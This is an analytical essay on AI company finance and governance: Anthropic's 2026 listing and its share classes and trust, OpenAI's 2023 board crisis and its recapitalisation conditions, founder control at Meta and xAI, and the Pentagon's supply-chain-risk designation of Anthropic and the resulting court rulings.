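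Anthropic also warned that its public positions on safety and regulation could provoke retaliation. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* (2026), citing Politico, lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions affecting employees. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic also saw a risk in not taking a position. These warnings suggest that Amodei's campaign for regulation is a commercial risk as well as possible marketing, though a company's lawyers would probably have listed the risk even if they thought it was small.

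### How OpenAI, Google and Meta pay for AI

OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than Google's or Meta's is, because OpenAI also depends on selling AI and raising money from investors. In October 2026 it was trying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It reportedly sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Brockman thought it would be ready to go public by 2027. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had reported faster growth since releasing GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue at $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

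OpenAI was using the success of a new model to attract investors within weeks of shelving the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its need for money evidently did not force it to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Sales of the new model may have made that decision easier. A company preparing to go public also wants to avoid a scandal as well as grow fast, and another break-in during the fundraising could have frightened investors away.

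Google and Meta can pay for AI largely from advertising. In 2024 Google's parent, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion, and Meta made about $62 billion. Neither needs revenue from its next model to pay for its computers, so they should be able to afford a delay more easily than companies that do.

Their conduct does not suggest that this makes them more cautious. Both opposed California's SB 1047, and Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. A profitable older business can also be a reason to hurry. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in an advertisement. Investors worried that Google was falling behind in search, which probably explains the size of the loss better than the mistake itself.

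SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, sells computing power to Anthropic and also owns a rival developer. Anthropic's payments therefore help to support a competitor. If Anthropic slowed down and needed less capacity in future, SpaceX would gain ground on it but lose some potential sales.

### Investors without votes

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's co-founders, but investors can influence the company by deciding whether to fund it again. Amodei discussed this in the message to staff about Gulf investment that *WIRED* published in July 2025.

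He estimated that at least $100 billion of capital was available in the Middle East. He wanted investors there to have a financial stake but no control, and worried that the prospect of further funding would give them "soft power" over Anthropic. He planned to see how much the company could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

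Anthropic carried out the plan within two months of the message. That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's $13 billion funding round.

The message is a rare account of a leader weighing an ethical decision against the need for capital, though Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and may have written it with a leak in mind. It shows that he saw future dependence on investors as a danger before the money arrived, but not that any investor asked Anthropic to weaken a safeguard.

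Anthropic had far more cash by the time it listed, but it had also promised to spend far more. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they profit from its growth as both suppliers and shareholders. They would have reason to dislike a long pause, and although their shares carry no votes, Anthropic needs their products.

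### Leaders' and employees' shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company. Each was worth more than $20 billion when the company went public, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A founder with $20 billion of shares who fulfilled the pledge would have $4 billion left. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the founder $400 million and the founder's charities $1.6 billion.

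The pledge to donate reduces a founder's personal reward from a high share price, but it does not remove the incentive to seek one. A founder who believes the donations will save lives may want a high price more than someone who would keep the money.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of shares the day after the listing. Each sold less than 2% of their shares, so nearly all their wealth still depends on Anthropic.

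The best evidence that wealth is not Amodei's main motive is that Anthropic decided on and disclosed the training delay before it sold the shares. A lower offer price would have cost both him and the company money. The evidence would be stronger if anyone could show that the delay reduced what investors would pay. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, but The Paypers links the fall to a briefing on the company's finances and a drop in technology shares.

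The listing also made thousands of employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Some employees could sell part of their shares on the first day, and further sales become possible around earnings announcements. An engineer waiting to sell has a reason to dislike a delay or an embarrassing disclosure just before one of those dates. After selling, the engineer can more easily afford to object or resign.

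### Whether caution pays

The safer decision is sometimes also the more profitable one. A bank that lets an AI agent use its systems wants one that does not leak data or exceed its instructions. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months, while the company presented itself as the careful developer. But many of these customers came for Claude's ability to write code, and nobody has worked out how much of the growth came from Anthropic's reputation and how much from its products.

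Business customers have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect them than for ones that protect strangers. A bank, for example, benefits directly from a model that obeys instructions, but much less from a filter that stops someone else from using the model to develop a biological weapon.

A reputation for safety can help an AI company recruit, and it may be worth spending money on when a small number of researchers can determine which company has the best model. The reputation helps only while those researchers believe it. If they come to think the company has broken its promises, those who joined because of its reputation may be more likely to leave.

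Liability is another reason for caution. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.5 trillion could cover only 15%. The threat of lawsuits therefore encourages a company to prevent moderate harm, but gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

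Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies' value fell substantially as injury rates rose, so injuries hurt shareholders as well as workers. Companies short of cash still had more injuries. A company that needs its cash for this month's bills can pass up a safeguard that would be profitable over ten years.

Anthropic's share price has been too volatile to show whether investors reward caution. The company sold its shares at $83 in its IPO, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91. *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* (Hindustan Times) links the fall to a wider sell-off in AI stocks and the large number of shares on the market.

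Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. *Financial Times* figures cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) imply that the shares were at about $92 before the announcement, already roughly 12% above their low. They rose another 15.9% that day. By 3 December they had reached $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

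Other factors besides index funds' purchases could explain the rise on 30 November. The investment bank Baird began covering Anthropic that day and set a target price of $125. Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have bought shares because they thought its models were more powerful, even as Amodei promised to slow down.

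The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay, so the share price may have reflected it before the announcement. The rise in the share price makes it unlikely that investors saw the announcement as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they valued the caution. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after many unexpected delays, including some long enough to reduce revenue.

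## Company structures meant to protect safety decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a public mission into their legal form and given a separate body power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's investors can sell their shares if they dislike a safety delay, but they cannot vote out the people who ordered it. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each leave control with a single founder. These arrangements matter for safety only if they change who makes the decision when caution is expensive. OpenAI's board learned in 2023 that having the legal right to decide may not be enough.

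### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations registered in Delaware, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects.

Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose a company estimates from tests that a new model has a 0.1% to 2% chance of helping someone carry out a major attack. Directors would meet this standard if they delayed the release for three months at a cost of $3 billion, and probably also if they released the model with a few extra filters. The duty therefore protects a board from its shareholders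 when it acts cautiously, but does little to stop it from releasing a model carelessly.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Many employees could meet the threshold, since NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that 5,300 of them hold $232 billion of equity, an average of almost $44 million each. Other kinds of lawsuit remain open to non-shareholders harmed by a model.

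The duty matters most when someone tries to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can usually turn down a profitable opportunity if they think this serves the company's long-term interests, but once they are selling control, they must seek the best price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duties obliged them to accept it, even if they thought him unfit to police public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to that objection. The board of an AI company with this structure could likewise refuse a buyer it considered reckless.

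A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. In Delaware, it normally needs only the approval of shareholders holding a majority of the voting shares. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has added two further layers of control, a trust and a company owned by its founders. The cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of shares:

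| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors, a majority of the board |
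| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits. Public investors can buy only Class A shares, and even if all Class A holders voted together, they would have 49.9% of the general vote.

Dario Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders jointly control the company's Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to InfoCom.

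The founders' power has no fixed end date. It begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The full process takes about 18 months, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* put the wait at about three years when the first version of the prospectus came out. The trust would keep its right to elect directors. According to The Standard, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

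Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic says they own no shares in the company and are paid only for their work. Under Delaware law it is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a stated aim and not to enrich beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's original power to fill one of five board seats, which was due to grow to three.

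Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined a month before the listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds would have to rely heavily on others to judge whether a model was dangerous.

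### If the trust wants to stop a release

Suppose all seven of Anthropic's founders want to release a finished model, but the trustees have seen the test results and think it is unsafe.

The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. They don't manage the company and have no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It is also unclear whether the decision would reach the board, so the model could come out on Tuesday unless a director raises the matter. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board.

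If a director does raise it, four of the board's seven members can vote to order a delay and to dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order. NPR counts four directors as the trust's appointees, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three outright. In that account, the general shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

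The trust can replace its three directors if they refuse to vote for a delay. It can't replace the seventh director against the committee's wishes, so it can be sure of only three votes. The trust's own power helped create this limit, because Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder from its usual rule that independent directors oversee nominations. According to The Standard, the trust's hold over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, and Anthropic has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

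The trust's directors may also disagree with the trustees, because a director must exercise independent judgement and cannot simply follow instructions from whoever appointed them. Vacancies matter too. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October and that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. Amodei could therefore have settled a three–three vote on a release.

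If the seventh director sides with the trust and the board votes four to three for a delay, the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, but they can try to dissolve the trust. According to NPR, all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders would have to approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in such a dispute, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

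The need for unanimity is the trust's best protection, because a single founder who shared the trustees' doubts could prevent them from being overruled. A shareholder vote would also take weeks to arrange, while the board's order would apply at once, so the trust could delay the model for a while even if it later lost the vote. But the trust agreement was not public in October, so outsiders could not check whether it offered quicker ways to overrule the trustees.

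Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the trust as experimental and explained that, by design, large supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

If instead investors wanted the release and the founders did not, the investors could not win a general vote or elect a majority of the board, and a court would probably accept the delay as a reasonable balance of interests. Anthropic's structure therefore protects safety decisions much better from investors than from the founders.

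### How OpenAI's board lost to its employees

OpenAI's board has already fought with its chief executive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat or vote on the board.

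By that November the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Altman had recently clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

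On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, wanted him back too. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

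On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors asked Anthropic about a merger, but the two companies did not merge.

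Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat, which it gave up the following summer.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety has a safety problem even if no particular model worries its members. The dismissal was therefore not a simple test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model.

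The board could not uphold its decision because OpenAI's employees could leave, which would have left the board in control of very little. Nobody had outvoted the directors, and no investor had the right to remove them. But Microsoft had offered to hire the employees, and it had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, many of the same people would probably have built similar models at a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. A director who cared only about safety could have concluded that backing down was safer.

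The directors weakened their position by not explaining themselves. Employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew or trust an accusation that lacked details. The directors might have kept some employees' support by publishing evidence, although a group with that much money at stake would have been hard to persuade.

Anthropic's trust would face the same problem. Directors who dismissed Amodei to stop a release would depend on employees to keep working without him. Those employees now hold far more valuable shares than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and they may also be able to vote on whether the trust continues.

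### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure under which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with both, and objections from former employees and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

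OpenAI completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft took about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' returns aside.
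- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- The chair of that committee may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give notice before major changes to its governance.

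The first of these goes beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. Directors in the earlier example could weigh $3 billion of lost revenue against the chance of an attack, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the money at all. The attorneys general can also hold OpenAI to its promises without owning any shares. At Anthropic, by contrast, the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the terms of the trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum's account.

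But the committee has to choose to step in. Stokel-Walker points out that under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks such directors may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept two people out of this dual role: Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

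The conditions give the committee a clear legal power, which the 2023 board did not need because it could already do as it liked. The conditions do not stop employees from leaving, but a halt of a few weeks would probably not provoke another revolt, whereas dismissing Altman again might. The committee is therefore better placed than the old board, as long as it can act on a single model without a fight over who runs the company.

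### Founder control at Meta and xAI, and DeepMind's place inside Google

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but holds more than half of the votes. No trust or foundation can replace Meta's directors. He could therefore delay a model for a year or release one that most shareholders thought dangerous.

Meta's shareholders have sometimes pushed for stronger safeguards, but Zuckerberg's votes protected him from them as well as from any investors who wanted faster growth. The company resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

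SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Musk extra votes when it went public in June 2026, so xAI is also under one man's control. His views had very probably already influenced Grok's instructions.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never named the members. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for an independent legal structure, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold just over half of the votes in its parent, Alphabet. Hassabis can argue for caution, but he has no shareholder votes or legal trust that would let him insist on it.

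### Whether ownership keeps a mission steady

The longest record of a structure like OpenAI's comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies also had better reputations and kept their employees longer.

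A founder who gives a company to a foundation may already have run it patiently, so the foundation may not deserve all the credit. Survival is also an easier mission to keep than AI safety. A Danish foundation usually wants its company to last, and so do the managers and employees. A safety mission sometimes requires a company to give up business, which managers and employees have reason to resist.

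Novo Nordisk's foundation did show that an owner with votes can prevail over a company's board. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in obesity drugs, the foundation wanted faster change. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over as company chairman. But the foundation used its power to make the company more competitive, and it wasn't in conflict with employees over a popular leader.

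Research on dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, is less encouraging. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies were worth less when insiders held more votes, and worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits. Anthropic's founders hold a much larger part of the votes than of the shares. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that dual-class companies started out more highly valued than similar companies, but the advantage faded in the years after listing. One explanation is that a founder's judgement is most valuable while the company is young.

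Both studies measure value to shareholders, who might think a company is worth less if it spends money on public safety. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic with the New York Times Company, which is a better precedent for a mission that costs money. A family trust elects most of that company's directors, and the family has long defended this arrangement as protecting the newspaper's independence. The family is free to put that independence ahead of profit, just as Anthropic's founders can with safety.

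Few benefit corporations have gone public, and most of those are far smaller than Anthropic. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) studied the purposes stated in the charters of listed benefit corporations and found most too vague to have much legal force. When the software company Veeva asked its shareholders in 2021 to approve becoming a benefit corporation, they agreed almost unanimously, which suggests they did not expect the change to cost them much.

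Anthropic's founders could outvote an activist investor. Etsy, an online market for crafts, shows what can happen without founder control. It went public in 2015 with a certificate of social responsibility from the nonprofit B Lab. In 2017 an activist investor attacked its costs, and the board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs. Etsy then gave up the certificate, because keeping it would have meant becoming a public benefit corporation.

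### A shield for a few people's convictions

Founder control lets founders' views prevail over those of investors, whether or not the founders are the more cautious side. Etsy is an example in favor of founder control, while Meta's dispute over children's safety is an example against it.

Anthropic reduces the danger by spreading control among seven founders. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of no longer caring about safety within the next ten years, a company controlled by one founder would have a 10% chance of losing its protection. A company where at least four of seven founders had to stop caring would have about a 0.3% chance.

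Anthropic's founders, however, are not independent of one another. They left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and each has a fortune tied up in the company. An argument or threat that persuaded one of them would probably persuade others, so the true figure would be much closer to 10%.

The trust is supposed to guard against this, but it is weakest when all seven founders agree with one another and disagree with the trustees. Anthropic could strengthen the trust by letting it fill the seventh seat without the nominating committee's consent, and by publishing the trust agreement. Neither change would give investors more power over safety decisions.

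## Pressure from governments

Special share classes don't protect a company from the government of the country where it operates. Besides passing laws, a government can put pressure on an AI developer through its purchasing decisions, investigations, and public praise or attacks. In 2026 the Trump administration used most of these methods against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude.

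### Levers that need no new law

A contract is the mildest form of government pressure, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn it down. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Nine months of payments at that maximum would equal about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, so the company could afford to lose the contract.

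Blacklisting does far more damage because it reaches other customers. If the government forbids its contractors to use a product, a software firm that sells to both the army and hospitals may stop using it for all its customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

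Export controls let officials keep a technology from foreigners. An investigation takes up a company's time and can expose its internal records, as the Federal Trade Commission's current investigation may. Investigations can also make a company more careful if the investigators ask about safety.

A public attack by the president can worry customers and investors within a day. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was an early, mild example. During the Pentagon dispute, 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. The government can also help a company. In January 2025 Trump launched Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, at the White House. Rivals notice which companies gain or suffer, and may change their behaviour before anyone asks them to.

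### The line between persuasion and coercion

American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but the First Amendment forbids them to use their power to punish or suppress views they dislike. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The association claimed that she also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. In such cases, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals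 court later rejected the association's claim for damages, ruling that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

Vullo pressured third parties to hurt a speaker. When officials punish the speaker directly, a court asks whether the speech was protected, whether the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. If all three are true, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

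The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. A defence secretary can call a supplier's terms foolish and buy from a rival. A case is harder to judge when the supplier's opinion and its contract terms are nearly the same, as Anthropic's were.

### From the contract to the blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic. The terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. They forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

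That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December to March. The emails were courteous, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei also published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

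On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

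Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

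### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
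| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction, in San Francisco, also suspended Trump's and Hegseth's bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

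Lin ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In its four-page memorandum on the risk, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

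The dates support her. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on 27 February, but Michael dated the memorandum justifying it 2 March. The memorandum may still give the real reason, but it cannot show that officials had that reason when they made the decision three days earlier.

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this, because he tied his threat to a contract term and made it two days before Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic would probably have avoided the designation by giving in. But a dispute over contract terms explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic. The desire to make an example of a critic is a much better explanation for why a military contractor could no longer use Claude to run its payroll.

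The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's conclusions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court held that a supplier's motive does not matter under the broader law. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse some tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the company's free-speech claim.

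Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could apply to every frontier AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them blacklisted. The officials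 were predicting how the ruling would affect other developers, and gave no example of one that had already dropped a safeguard.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. No decision had been reported by early December.

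The narrower designation therefore no longer applies, but the broader one remains in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use it for other customers, and other federal agencies can buy it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one valid designation is enough to bar contractors from using Claude in military work, so Anthropic's victory in California did not get it back into that work.

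### The Pentagon's best case

Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and Congress decides what those people may lawfully do. If a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected chief executive decides which lawful orders soldiers can carry out with its product. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if a supplier with different politics forbade the use of its software to defend an ally.

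Limits are also hard to apply in a crisis. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but an officer under missile attack would see the call as an obstacle.

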